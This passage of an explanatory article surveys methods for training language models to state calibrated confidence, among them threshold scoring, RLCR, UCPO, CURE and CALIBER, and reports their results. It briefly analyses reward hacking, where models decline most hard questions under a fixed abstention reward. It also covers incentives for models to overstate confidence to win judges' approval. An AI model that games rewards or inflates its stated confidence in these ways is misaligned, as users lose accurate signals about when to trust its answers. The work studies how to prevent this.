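AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, uses a threshold of 50% confidence. With a threshold of 75%, a model that is 60% confident in an answer should decline to give it.

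One threshold tests only whether the model knows which side of it an answer falls on. A model could pass at 50% without distinguishing a 55% chance from a 95% one. Testing at many thresholds fills the gap, and it leads back to the rewards above. Suppose the threshold is random, and the model counts as answering whenever its stated confidence exceeds it. If thresholds have density w(t), the average scores are

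$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Tan and colleagues prove that this always gives a reward under which honesty is optimal and deliberate errors bring no gain. Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more common, gives exactly RLCR's reward, while making every threshold equally likely gives the Brier-log hybrid. So grading that penalises errors and training that penalises inaccurate confidence are versions of the same idea.

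A model that declines to answer may withhold something useful, and the right threshold for declining depends on how serious a mistake would be, which differs between a pub quiz and a prescription. If the model states its confidence instead, each user can decide whether to rely on the answer. But a benchmark based on abstention is easier to apply to existing models, since they don't have to report a number.

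Rewarding expressions of uncertainty directly is riskier. *UCPO*, a 2026 method for training models to express uncertainty, aims to fix the reward hacking and overconfidence that earlier uncertainty rewards caused. Such problems can arise when the reward for declining is fixed. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0, and declining 0.3, the model should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 30%. It may then decline almost all hard questions and never decline easy ones. UCPO adjusts the reward for uncertainty to the question's difficulty and the model's progress, and compares uncertain replies separately from definite ones.

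### Confidence in each claim of a long answer

A biography may contain 20 claims, some certain and some doubtful, and a reader can't tell from a single confidence figure which ones to check. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train models to break an answer into separate claims and state a confidence for each. An automatic checker, VeriScore, compares every claim with retrieved evidence. The system can then drop claims below a chosen confidence and show the confidence beside the rest.

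Their method, CURE, has three stages after the model learns the format:

1. Reinforcement learning teaches it to make relevant claims that can be verified and that match its reasoning.
2. DPO corrects its confidence. Another language model revises the confidence figures in an answer to fit the checker's verdicts, and the revised version becomes the preferred one.
3. GRPO improves the claims. The reward applies only to the words of the claims, so it doesn't directly train the confidence figures.

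In the last stage, each claim scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus a fixed 0.6. A right claim therefore adds 0.4 and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of t = 0.6, since the ratio of penalty to reward, 0.6/0.4, equals t/(1 − t).

Liu and Wang keep calibration separate because a combined reward worked poorly. When they added a Brier term to the GRPO reward, much as RLCR does, about 95% of the model's confidence figures were above 0.9. Training had made most of the claims correct, so high confidence was usually safe. GRPO also compares whole answers that make different claims, so most of the difference in reward comes from the claims rather than from the confidence in them. The two answers in each DPO pair, however, make the same claims.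 The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on FactBench, a set of open-ended factual prompts.

| Training | Accuracy of claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Combined reward, best version | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| DPO calibration | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO calibration, then GRPO | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

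CURE was better than the combined reward at ranking right claims above wrong ones. Liu and Wang conclude that the combined reward fails to produce meaningful calibration, but its Brier score was slightly better than CURE's. Their formula for the combined reward is also flawed because it gives every claim an extra point before the Brier penalty. With the deduction per claim set at 0.6, even a false claim stated with zero confidence gets a reward of 0.4. A version without the extra point might have done better.

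Results on biographies were more mixed. Accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC from 0.691 to 0.676. The original model's confidence came from its token probabilities, so the two models differ in their confidence signals as well as their training. Filtering out doubtful claims makes answers less complete, though at suitable settings CURE was both more accurate and more complete than the original model.

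### New tasks and missing answers

To use any of the scoring-rule methods, developers must know whether each training answer was right. They have reliable checks for mathematics, some programming and short factual questions. They could train models on these tasks and hope that the habit of judging confidence carries over to everything else.

The results for RLCR support this in part. On the six other question sets, its AUROC was 0.68, almost the same as on HotpotQA, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The model ranked its answers by how likely they were to be right about as well as before, but its stated confidence was much less accurate. On a new subject, a user could trust that an answer given with 80% confidence is more likely to be right than one given with 50%, but not that it has an 80% chance of being right.

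Damani and colleagues suggest that reasoning about uncertainty in words may help a model's confidence transfer to other subjects. A version of their model that first learned to imitate uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 was the best calibrated after mathematics training, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the Brier target is the share of sampled attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates whether that answer is right, and the target is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. If 6 of 16 attempts succeed, the first target is 37.5% for all 16. On a mathematics set, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method using only one confidence estimate. It also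 had the best ECE and Brier score on two of three question sets unlike its training data.

Finlay and colleagues argue that a target of 1 or 0 would be a poor match for confidence given before reasoning. In expectation, that target calls for the same confidence as the success rate, since the ones and zeros average to the success rate. The success rate is probably the better target because it is less noisy. For confidence given after answering, the success rate would be the wrong target, because it is the same for right and wrong answers to the same question.

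These tests of transfer still use questions with reference answers. They can't show whether confidence is accurate in advice about a career or a legal dispute, where a developer might have only human judgements to train on. With those as the outcome, a proper scoring rule rewards an accurate forecast of what the judge will say. If a judge accepts every right answer and a share e of wrong ones, the best confidence to state is

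$$q^{*} = p + (1-p)\,e$$

In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people accepted about 40% of wrong answers even before training. At that rate, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating 70% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and 46% in one with a 10% chance. If the judges also see the stated confidence and find errors harder to notice in confident answers, e rises with q, which strengthens the incentive to overstate confidence.

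Automatic checkers make mistakes too. If a checker marks a true claim as false because no page in the search results supports it, training on that verdict lowers the model's confidence in obscure facts. Tan and colleagues warn that mistakes in checking answers can carry over into a model's confidence.

### Combining accurate confidence with approval

A commercial model has to please people as well as answer test questions, so a developer may want to combine a calibration reward with an ordinary reward model. Suppose the reward model adds up to b points as stated confidence goes from 0 to 100%, in a straight line, and the Brier penalty has weight λ. The model then maximises bq − λ(q − p)², apart from terms that don't depend on q, and the best confidence is

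$$q^{*} = p + \frac{b}{2\lambda}$$

up to a limit of 100%. If b is 0.5 and λ is 1, the model overstates its confidence by 25 points, and everything above a 75% chance becomes a claim of certainty. Answers below that keep their order, so some discrimination survives. Reducing the bias to 5 points would take a penalty five times as heavy. Correcting the reward model first, by PPO-M or by removing the hedging direction, would shrink b and make the two goals easier to combine.

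The order of training matters for the same reason. Damani and colleagues started from a base model and finished with RLCR, so their results don't show how much calibration would remain after a later round of preference training with a biased reward model.

Leng and colleagues offer some evidence that PPO-M and PPO-C do little harm to general quality. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored by a language model, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of technical requests, the scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7. These benchmarks test whether the model is still a capable assistant, but not how people react when it says it is 55% sure.

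People may react badly to a model's stated confidence even when it is accurate. In Poelitz and colleagues' experiment, hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty made participants reject many right moves along with the wrong ones. A model with an AUROC of 0.68, as RLCR had on new tasks, will also give low confidence to many right answers. Users may learn to ignore these warnings, or may prefer a competitor's model that never gives any. Testing this would require a similar experiment with a model trained on a scoring rule, in which people see the stated confidence, decide which answers to check, and then say which model they prefer.
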